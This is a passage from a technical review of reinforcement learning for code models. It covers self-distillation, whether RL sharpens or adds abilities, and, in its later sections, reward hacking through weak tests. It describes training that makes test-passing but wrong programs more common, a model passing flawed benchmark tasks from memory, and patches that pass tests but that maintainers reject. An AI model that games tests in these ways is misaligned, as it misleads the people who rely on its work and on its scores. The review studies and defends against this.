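SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models, much better on the larger ones, and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weak model presumably can't use an error report well, so the probabilities it assigns after seeing the feedback are a poor training target. A mixture of 90% GRPO advantage and 10% SDPO advantage worked better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse for Qwen3-8B.

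Better credit assignment explained only part of the gain. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each program, so that every token in it again got the same credit, the method still beat GRPO. The feedback evidently contained useful information beyond where the mistake was.

The kind of feedback mattered a lot. After 60 steps, training with error reports alone reached 39.9%, training with passing programs alone reached 42.6%, and training with both reached 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat the attempt. So the passing programs, which the model found by luck, contributed at least as much as the error reports.

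#### Training and testing on the same problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested the model on the same 131 problems it had trained on, using a random half of each problem's tests in training and all of them in the final evaluation. This overlap is a serious problem for the comparison. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods was even, but it measured how quickly a model learns to solve these particular problems. The overlap also makes the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5%, hard to interpret.

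Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment, using half of the problems for training and half for testing. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after 200 steps.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

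The models trained with SDPO learned real solutions to the training problems, since their programs also passed tests the models hadn't trained on. But what they learned didn't carry over to new problems. They also wrote fewer distinct solutions per problem than models trained with GRPO.

Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with the Qwen models. SDPO had been ahead after 80 steps, when Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods. With Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems.

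Each half of the collection has only about 65 problems, so the 2.5-point fall for Qwen3-8B amounts to fewer than two problems. A model might also generalise better from a larger training set. The contrast between gains of about 17 points on old problems and none on new ones is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since each result averages four training runs.

A test of the gradients supports the same conclusion. Adhinarta and colleagues proved that distillation from an ideal teacher starts in the same direction as the policy gradient. But on Qwen3 models, they found that SDPO's gradients agreed less well than GRPO's with the direction that would improve results on held-out problems, and often pointed away from it. A model that has read the feedback is therefore not a close substitute for the ideal teacher.

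Learning a single problem makes sense if somebody needs that problem solved. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on nine questions that Qwen3-8B hardly ever solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a continuing conversation with feedback. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the questions, which took it 321 attempts.

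### Attempts to repair self-distillation

One explanation for the poor transfer is that the teacher has information the student won't have later. If the teacher's prompt contains a passing program, the teacher may assign higher probability to whatever resembles that program, and the student can learn to imitate it without learning how to find the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this family of methods in mathematics and names collapse, a progressive narrowing of the model's ways of reasoning, as its main failure.

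In science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, which Hübotter and colleagues counted as an improvement. A teacher that already has the solution has little need to write "wait" and check its work. However, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing such expressions of uncertainty too strongly can make reasoning substantially worse, even if all the training answers are correct.

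#### Subtracting what fits any problem

*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines which tokens SDPO rewards. In one example, `import` and a stock phrase about solving the problem efficiently got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Such tokens can make good feedback more likely in general, even if they are unrelated to the particular problem.

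Their correction, CREDIT, swaps the problem x for an unrelated one, x′, and keeps the attempt and the feedback. The new advantage is

A(v) − 0.1 × log π(v | x′, f, c)

A token with a probability of 90% under the wrong problem gains 0.01 from the second term, while one with a probability of 0.1% gains 0.69, so the stock phrases lose credit relative to other tokens. The change took 1% more time per step and raised the LiveCodeBench score from 48.1% to 49.8%, which is about two more problems solved. Weights above 0.1 made the results worse. Shen and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems as Hübotter and colleagues, so their result doesn't address the failure on new problems.

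#### Teaching the model to revise first

In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) first train the model to revise its answers. The model writes an answer, receives only a pass or fail result, and then rephrases the answer or starts again. They fine-tune the model on about 6,000 cases in which the second answer was correct. This trained reviser then becomes the teacher. Its prompt contains the attempt and the pass or fail result, but no error report and no other solution.

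They trained on about 15,000 Codeforces samples and held out 500 questions for testing. All the methods had the same computing budget.

| Model | Training | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| | Test filtering | 50.9% | 68.0% |
| | GRPO | 52.2% | 62.6% |
| | Revision training only | 52.7% | 74.4% |
| | Both phases | 56.1% | 82.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | None | 31.7% | 32.4% |
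| | Test filtering | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| | GRPO | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| | Revision training only | 42.8% | 59.6% |
| | Both phases | 43.5% | 57.8% |

These gains are on problems outside the training set, so self-distillation can generalise under some conditions. But much of the improvement came from the first phase, which is ordinary next-token training on the model's own corrections. The second phase clearly helped Qwen on code, but it raised Olmo's score on one benchmark by 0.7 points and lowered it on the other by 1.8. It more dependably shortened answers, which revision training had made very long.

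The teacher's prompt here includes the failed attempt, and including it lowered the scores in SDPO. The difference is probably that the reviser has been trained to abandon a bad attempt, while SDPO's teacher starts without that training.

#### When to use the feedback

Even large models don't always benefit from error reports. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a model with 120 billion parameters on KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors. The average score was 26.3% with execution feedback in the teacher's prompt and 30.4% without it. Results varied by around 20 points between runs, so the averages are imprecise, but the score with feedback was lower in all three pairs of runs. One suggested explanation is that the error messages contain no new information for a model of this size. If so, there would be a limit to the trend towards larger gains in larger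 models.

*I-SDPO* (2026) treats the self-teacher as temporary support, most useful while every attempt at a problem fails. Once some attempts succeed, the rewards are a more reliable guide, and the teacher's bias can interfere with them. On science questions, this approach averaged 70.3%, which was 4.6 points more than SDPO and 13.6 more than GRPO. Nobody has yet shown the same improvement for code.

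*Le Critique* (2026) objects to the distillation loss itself, because the model that best matches a teacher may not be the one that passes the most tests. It proposes giving the extra information to a value model instead, like the critic in PPO, which uses it only to predict the reward. An accurate value model can reduce the noise in each token's credit while the policy gradient still points, on average, towards a higher reward.

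## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

In the experiment by Adhinarta and colleagues, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on new LiveCodeBench problems by 3.7 points. A gain like this could mean that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it became more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Pass@1 can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it rises in both cases.

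### Comparing pass@k before and after training

The usual test compares pass@k before and after training, for k = 1 and for k in the hundreds. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the starting model should catch up given enough attempts, but if training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead.

Suppose a model solves each of 10 problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves 6 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 4.

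| Samples per problem | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The curves cross at 46 samples. Training has made the model 27 times as likely to succeed at the first attempt, but the model can no longer solve four problems that it could solve before.

The test can show only that a model failed to solve a problem in the samples drawn, not that it never could. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples, so the problem will usually look unsolvable.

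### Crossing curves in code

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the dispute its present form in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For code, they tested two public models trained with GRPO. CodeR1-Zero started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started from a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, as in the worked example, each trained model did better than its starting model with few samples, but the starting model overtook it with many.

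Yue and colleagues also listed which of about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems the smaller model solved at least once. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, 19 of them the same. The trained model therefore missed four problems that the starting model had solved, and solved one that it hadn't. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will miss it in all 128 samples about 28% of the time. But they fit the claim that the starting model could already produce most of the trained model's solutions.

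Both starting models had already had some post-training. Yue and colleagues followed common practice in choosing them, because reinforcement learning for code is unstable and less effective when it starts from a raw pre-trained model. The code results therefore show what reinforcement learning added to these post-trained models. They don't show that next-token pre-training had supplied the solutions, and in DeepCoder's case the earlier distillation may have supplied many of them.

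The mathematics experiments did start from raw models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out problems.

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. With further training, pass@1 rose little and pass@256 fell more. Six different algorithms gave a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, so the choice of algorithm mattered little here too.

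Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the distilled version stayed well ahead at every k. This makes sense because a teacher's answers can contain steps that the student would practically never sample. But they measured this only on mathematics, and it may not hold equally for code. In the Agnostics experiments on Fortran, a small amount of distillation achieved much less than reinforcement learning, at least for single attempts.

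### How solid the crossings are

An apparent crossing between pass@k curves can be an accident of sampling, and estimates for neighbouring k tend to err together because they come from the same samples. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, applied a stricter test, which requires the trained model to be ahead at some small k and behind at some larger k, with a 95% confidence band that covers all values of k at once. Of nine public models tested on mathematics with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one passed. It passed narrowly, and no longer did after a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine belong to a family that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

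The other crossings may still be real. For one of the models, Yang calculated that the test would detect a crossing of the estimated size only 14% of the time, even with 256 samples for each of 1,000 problems. Adding more problems would help much more than adding more samples per problem.

The token limit was a serious problem because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and the starting models often write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one of them ran out on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% after training. Yang also tested DeepScaleR and ProRL, two models with 1.5 billion parameters, on 542 Python problems. ProRL had an unusually long training run. With 8,000 tokens, both beat their starting model at pass@1, and there was no reliable sign of a loss at larger k. Lowering the limit to 2,000 tokens reversed the conclusion. At least half of all answers ran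 out of tokens, and both models fell behind their starting model at every k up to 64.

Yang then raised the token limit to 32,000 and used 1,060 fresh competition math problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL now showed real crossings, with the models they were trained from overtaking them somewhere between 11 and 63 samples. DeepScaleR had gained 7.6 points at pass@1 and ProRL 11.4, but both lost about 2 points at pass@128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

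The losses came from a small minority of problems. Before training, the starting model solved two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Success on hard problems rose on average, but it fell to zero on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On those problems, the trained model had converged on one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. So these models did lose some abilities, but "sharpening" is a poor description of the effect on most hard problems.

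#### DeepCoder again

In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between DeepCoder and its starting model on the same 279 LiveCodeBench problems. This time DeepCoder stayed ahead throughout, and so did their own model, which had trained on about 200,000 programs instead of DeepCoder's 650,000.

The two results may not conflict. Ritter and colleagues drew only 20 samples per problem, and in the worked example the trained model is still far ahead at 20 samples, by 0.60 to 0.33. They also allowed answers of up to 64,000 tokens, twice as many as Yue and colleagues. On mathematics they drew up to 256 samples and still found gains over the starting model, a recent Qwen3 model trained to reason. This is better evidence that the starting model does not always catch up.

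### A puzzle language the model had never seen

Contest problems make it hard to know what a model could do before training, because similar problems appear all over the web. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DELTA, a collection of artificial programming tasks. One group of tasks is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions to the original puzzles existed only as images. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles.

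The prompt describes the language. One kind of component removes the first colour from a robot's tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end of the tape. In the main experiment, each factory had to accept tapes containing a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO also stayed at zero because every rollout failed. Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two stages.

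1. During a short warm-up, the reward was the fraction of tests that a program passed. Partial scores rose and soon levelled off, while fewer than 1% of programs passed every test.
2. The reward then switched to all or nothing. For about 450 steps, the share of complete passes still stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly to almost 100%.

The trained model also solved nearly all of the 100 test puzzles, which it had not trained on. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", meaning generalisation that appears suddenly after long training without visible progress. The delay is partly explained by the sample size: each step sampled 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would give, on average, less than one passing program per step to learn from. A 14-billion-parameter model from a different family showed the same long plateau and sudden rise on these puzzles.

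This is the strongest evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only sharpen existing abilities. The starting model failed at every k measured, and no stronger model supplied answers.

#### Whether the pieces were already there

Partial scores can guide training only if some of the model's programs already pass more tests than others. So before training, the model must have been able to write valid factories that sorted some tapes correctly.

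Suppose a correct program needs five parts, and the model gets each part right 15% of the time, independently of the others. The whole program is then right about 0.008% of the time (0.15⁵), and the model will fail about 99% of such problems even with 128 attempts at each. If training raises the rate for each part to 40%, about 1% of programs are right, which is enough for all-or-nothing rewards to work. At 99% per part, about 95% of programs are right. Training has only made the model more reliable at parts it could already write, but the model now usually solves problems that it almost never solved before.

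Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on whether one looks at a program's individual parts or the whole program. Most new programs are made of familiar parts, so someone who needs working software has good reason to look at the whole program.

Other experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that the model must already be able to use the component skills, or learn them readily. On a harder family of puzzles, the warm-up raised partial scores a little, but the model still never solved a puzzle completely. They also tried replacing the warm-up with practice on other puzzles. Practice at recognising colour patterns led to almost complete success on the main task, but practice at reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them did not, even though those puzzles were about as difficult.

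The warm-up does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Li, Liu and colleagues that partial credit brought no lasting advantage, since their models evidently found enough complete solutions without help. Sun and colleagues also found that partial credit was useful only as preparation for the stricter reward.

#### Transfer to other problems

Sun and colleagues studied transfer on a different task, so their results don't show how far the puzzle skills would transfer. The task was to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating polygons and give the position at a certain time. They trained the same Qwen model for 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds. The model sometimes solved these before training, so it needed no warm-up.

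| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| The same six kinds, basic | 70–85% |
| The same six kinds, easy | 50–75% |
| The same six kinds, medium | 15–50% |
| The same six kinds, hard | below 10% |
| New combinations of the trained kinds | 60–70% |
| Specially arranged paths that repeat forever | close to 0% |

The model's success on the new combinations is impressive because it had solved almost none of them before. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes combining easier, since a program can join two simulation modules without any new idea.

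They describe the repeating paths as qualitatively new and the failure as an inability to find a new kind of solution. A more ordinary explanation may be that the learned programs were approximations that worked for typical scenes, since a fully accurate simulator would handle repeating paths too. These tests also asked for positions at many moments instead of one, which gave small errors more chances to cause a failure.

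### Rare demonstrations in the training data

Sharpening can itself produce a large jump in performance. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) show this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a task simple enough to analyse. The input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. A neural network has great difficulty learning to give the product of a long list in one step, but easily learns to multiply one number at a time.

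In the training data, a share p of the examples are long and include every running product, while the rest give only the final answer. With 50 numbers and p = 25%, a Transformer trained on next-token prediction reproduced these proportions. A quarter of its sampled answers were long and correct, and the rest were short guesses that were right half the time, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

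When the model always chose its most probable next token, its accuracy fell to 50%. A long answer begins by repeating the first number in the list, and a short answer equals that number half the time. After writing that number, the model therefore continues with weight p or stops with weight (1 − p)/2, so stopping is more probable whenever p is below 1/3.

Suppose the trainer keeps only the correct answers and trains the model on them. All the long answers are kept, but only half of the short ones are, so the ratio of long to short doubles in each round. The share of long answers rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%. Once it passes one third, the long answer, which is always right, becomes the most probable one.

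In the experiments, a small amount of reinforcement learning raised the Transformer's accuracy from chance to 100%, while more than 10 million sequences of next-token training had left it at chance. Starting reinforcement learning too early could fail because the model had not yet learned the long method well enough. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the result for simpler linear models and repeated filtering. The number of filtering rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of long demonstrations in the training data, so even rare demonstrations can be enough.

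The model already used the right method in a quarter of its answers, so reinforcement learning taught it nothing new about parity. But if the most probable answer is always chosen, accuracy rises from about 50% to 100%. The theory assumes that the training data contain correct demonstrations of the task, which is plausible for common programming techniques but less so for an invented puzzle language. Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour in multiplication and school mathematics, but did not test code.

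### Lucky answers

Parity also shows a weakness in the pass@k test. There are only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, even if it can't compute parity.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that starting models catch up in mathematics because of lucky answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if the written chain of thought is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using another language model to check each chain of thought several times. On two years of the AIME mathematics contest, the starting model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024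 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

The effect was weak or absent on three other mathematics benchmarks. Yue and colleagues had also read their models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems the models could solve. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so luck can explain only part of the pattern. Training on right answers also does not guarantee good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that, on some tasks, models improved about as much when they trained without written reasoning as when they trained with it.

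The objection is much weaker for code. Even if every test had a yes-or-no answer, a program that answered at random would pass all 17 tests, the average number per problem in LiveCodeBench, only once in 131,072 attempts. A correct program is also useful regardless of the reasoning that came before it. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the crossings that Yue and colleagues found in code well, as long as the tests are thorough. Wen and colleagues also mention a case without a crossing, in which AceReason-Nemotron kept its lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench as K grew.

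### What favours each outcome

Reinforcement learning probably sharpens existing abilities when a model already solves the training problems some of the time and the reward depends only on complete success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when no rollout solves a problem, the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards. In DELTA, partial scores and related puzzles provided this structure. A model can also learn from a tiny success rate if the trainer samples enough programs, as with the Fortran model that began at 0.09%.

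Longer training seems able to either widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues (2025) designed ProRL for very long runs, with periodic resets and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL produced solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, with the largest gains where the starting model had been weak. Yang tested the ProRL-trained model and found a small loss at large k on competition mathematics. These findings are compatible, because a model can gain a whole type of puzzle and still lose a few individual problems elsewhere. In the GRPO runs by Yue and colleagues, which used one kind of problem and no such penalty, longer training mostly narrowed the range.

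The reward can also favour variety. Tu and colleagues cite work on theorem proving in which extra reward for unlikely correct answers, combined with longer training, increased success over many samples. They also warn that several well-known gains shrink or disappear when researchers compare both models using the same number of samples and the same prompts.

In two direct comparisons, supervised fine-tuning preserved or widened the range of problems a model could solve better than reinforcement learning did. Yang trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different versions of GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning, then drew up to 4,096 samples from each for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at around 200 samples per problem, while the fine-tuned model stayed ahead of it throughout. For code, *LUMOS* (2026) found that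 the two methods had similar pass@1 scores on HumanEval, but that supervised fine-tuning led by more as k increased.

The models in these pass@k comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters. Much larger training runs clearly bring large gains, and Kaplan credits reinforcement learning with much of Anthropic's recent progress. But a higher score after training doesn't show what the starting model could have done with a thousand attempts, so we can't tell from those gains whether reinforcement learning added abilities or sharpened existing ones.

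Sharpening is a disadvantage for a developer who searches through hundreds of samples with a good test suite, because the starting model may solve some problems that the trained model no longer can. These losses can also make later rounds of reinforcement learning less effective.

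## Weak tests and reward hacking

Running a program on tests gives a model information that next-token prediction doesn't, but only about the inputs in the suite. Versions A, B and C all pass a suite that contains only `total(0)`, so training on it doesn't make version A less common. Version A fails if `total(1)` is added, but a program that returns n still passes, because it is right for 0 and 1 and first fails at n = 2.

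Suppose a model writes version B 10% of the time, `return n` 30% of the time, and programs that fail at least one of these two tests the rest of the time. If training removes the failing programs and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, the model will write version B 25% of the time and `return n` 75% of the time. The average reward has risen from 0.4 to 1, but only 25% of the programs are correct. Training on tests has moved the semantic gap, which now lies between behaviour on the tested inputs and behaviour on all the others.

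### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a wrong program that passes the tests, and a false failure is a correct program that fails them. Tests with invalid inputs can cause false failures. The sum task allows only n ≥ 0, but a test writer might add a test with n = −2 and take the expected output from version B, which returns 0 because its loop never runs. Version C returns 1 for this input and fails, although it is correct for every input the task allows.

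Let p be the model's true success rate, f the share of wrong programs that pass, and g the share of correct programs that fail. Then

expected reward = p × (1 − g) + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (1 − f − g).

If the errors occurred at random across programs, f and g would be constants, and the slope of the expected reward would be (1 − f − g) times the slope of p. With f = 10% and g = 5%, the signal would be 15% weaker but still point in the right direction. However, a test suite usually makes the same errors every time. It accepts every copy of `return n`, so training can make that mistake more common.

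False passes matter most on hard problems. Suppose that 2% of wrong programs pass the tests. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 2% of its passing programs are wrong. That share rises to 15% if the model succeeds 10% of the time, and to 66% if it succeeds 1% of the time. A test suite that is good enough for an easy problem can therefore accept mostly wrong programs on a hard one. In fine-tuning on programs that passed the tests, the gain was almost proportional to the share of those programs that were correct.

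When a test wrongly fails a correct program, training makes the model less likely to write that program. If a test requires something missing from the problem statement, nearly every rollout fails, and a group in which all rollouts fail gives no training signal. The rare rollout that passes has guessed the missing detail or remembered it from pre-training, and it receives a large advantage that reinforces the guess.

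### Audits of function and contest benchmarks

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured false passes on HumanEval using EvalPlus, a system that generates extra tests. ChatGPT read each reference solution and proposed difficult inputs. A program then made many variants, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. Hand-written conditions screened out invalid inputs, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.

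The new tests lowered the pass@k scores of 26 models by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k, and two open models overtook ChatGPT. One problem required a sorted list of the distinct elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, which doesn't preserve order, yet it passed all the original tests. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

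Adding tests to a suite doesn't necessarily make it better. A reduced version of the EvalPlus suite, with about 16 tests per problem, was almost as effective as the full one. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, therefore judges a suite as a classifier, by the share of known correct programs it accepts and the share of known wrong ones it rejects. Its suites classify every program in its collection correctly, but they may still miss mistakes that don't appear in those programs.

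Later models also benefit from weak tests. *OJBench* (2025) found that every model it tested, including reasoning models such as o4-mini, scored lower as the number of test cases grew. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a false-pass rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, from a sample of 101 examples. On its own debugging tasks from the same source, 4 of the 216 passing repairs that differed from the reference were wrong (1.85%). Debugging starts from a program that is mostly right, which probably leaves less room for undetected mistakes.

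Even the official judges of programming contests sometimes accept incorrect programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes a way to look for them among 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted. A coding agent writes its own tests from the problem statement and one human solution, without seeing the official tests or the submissions. If an accepted program fails on a legal input, the official tests have missed a bug. Many datasets use AtCoder's verdicts to label programs as correct, so these errors can spread into training data and rewards.

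### Audits of repository benchmarks

False failures are also a large problem for tasks from real software projects. The tests usually come from the developer's original change, so they may check details that another good solution wouldn't share.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems:

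- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a specific implementation. One suite imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a valid solution under another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. OpenAI's method was better suited to finding false failures, since it concentrated on the tasks where a capable model kept failing.

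Models could still pass some of these tests by reproducing the original solution from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Training on such a task would reward a model for remembering the repository rather than for being able to repair it.

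OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated screening with agents flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. Most of the faults make correct solutions fail, but the engineers found that in 9.4% of the tasks the main problem was weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

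#### Passing patches that maintainers reject

METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers.

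Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected patches were false passes in the strict sense, because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others were functionally correct but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which are problems that unit tests aren't designed to detect.

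METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, while human developers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Maintainers also reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for 1 of 27 issues. This may be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a patch can fail a flawed test and also be wrong, and because OpenAI selected problems on which o3 had often failed.

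### Programs that write tests

A language model can write a test directly, as an input with its expected output, but the output may be wrong or the test may break the problem's rules. *Themis*, a system Ye, Liu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead has the model write programs that produce tests.

1. The model reads the problem and writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the stated limits. For the sum task, it would reject n = −2.
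2. The model writes a generator with separate functions for ordinary inputs, edge cases and complex inputs.
3. The system runs the generator, discards the inputs that the validator rejects, and runs a trusted solution on the rest to get the expected outputs.
4. It keeps a small set of tests that still catches the mistakes in a collection of wrong programs, which models of different sizes have written.

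Large inputs matter because contests also limit running time. If n can be a trillion, version B takes far too long and only version C is acceptable. Ye and colleagues call a program like version B a "slow positive" if it passes because every test input is small.

Using DeepSeek-R1 to write its programs, Themis produced test suites for 92.1% of the problems in TACO, a collection of contest problems. These suites caught 95.6% of the wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests. The reduced suites, with about 20 tests each, caught 94.7%. Ye and colleagues' reproduction of EvalPlus's method caught only 66.2% on these problems. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of DeepSeek-R1, Themis caught 88.5%, slightly less than the original tests.

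The 95.6% figure applies to mistakes that language models made when asked to imitate programmers of varying skill. A model trained with reinforcement learning may make other mistakes, particularly after training has removed the ones the test suite catches.

*AutoCode* (2025), another system for preparing contest problems, shows that its parts prevent different errors. Leaving out exhaustive inputs raised the share of wrong programs that passed to 1.7%, and leaving out random and extreme inputs raised it to 1.6%. Choosing the validator less carefully mainly raised the share of correct programs rejected, to 1.3%. A less carefully chosen checker, the program that judges outputs when several answers are acceptable, raised that share to 1.4%.

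#### The effect on training

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on different combinations of problems and tests. KodCode is a synthetic collection of problems with its own tests. The average score covers LiveCodeBench and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Training problems | Tests | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.9% | 57.2% |
| KodCode, random selection | Original | 16.4% | 56.7% |
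| KodCode, filtered | Original | 17.5% | 57.7% |
| KodCode, filtered | Themis | 19.4% | 58.8% |
| TACO | Original | 18.7% | 57.9% |
| TACO | Themis | 20.1% | 59.4% |

On the random selection from KodCode, the average reward soon approached 1, the advantages shrank almost to 0 and the model hardly changed. Weak tests can cause this, but so can easy problems, and the filter removed both easy problems and those with few tests. Comparing the two filtered rows therefore gives better evidence about the tests. There, the Themis tests added 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench, and on TACO they added 1.4. These gains are small and have no error bars, but the average also rose in both cases. *CodeContests+* (2025), a collection of contest problems with improved tests, likewise reports that better tests made reinforcement learning more effective.

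### Training a test writer alongside the coder

A fixed test suite can't adapt to new mistakes. Researchers have therefore trained models to write tests alongside programs, so that new tests can be based on recent failures. However, the programs and tests can share the same mistake. If the coder writes version A and the tests require `total(3)` to be 3, every program passes every test. If rewards depended only on whether programs passed these tests, training would reinforce the error in both program writing and test writing.

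#### CURE

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called CURE. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each training problem, and a sandbox runs every program on every test. Each problem also has a set of trusted tests, and programs earn rewards only for passing those, so the coder can't gain by satisfying a mistaken test.

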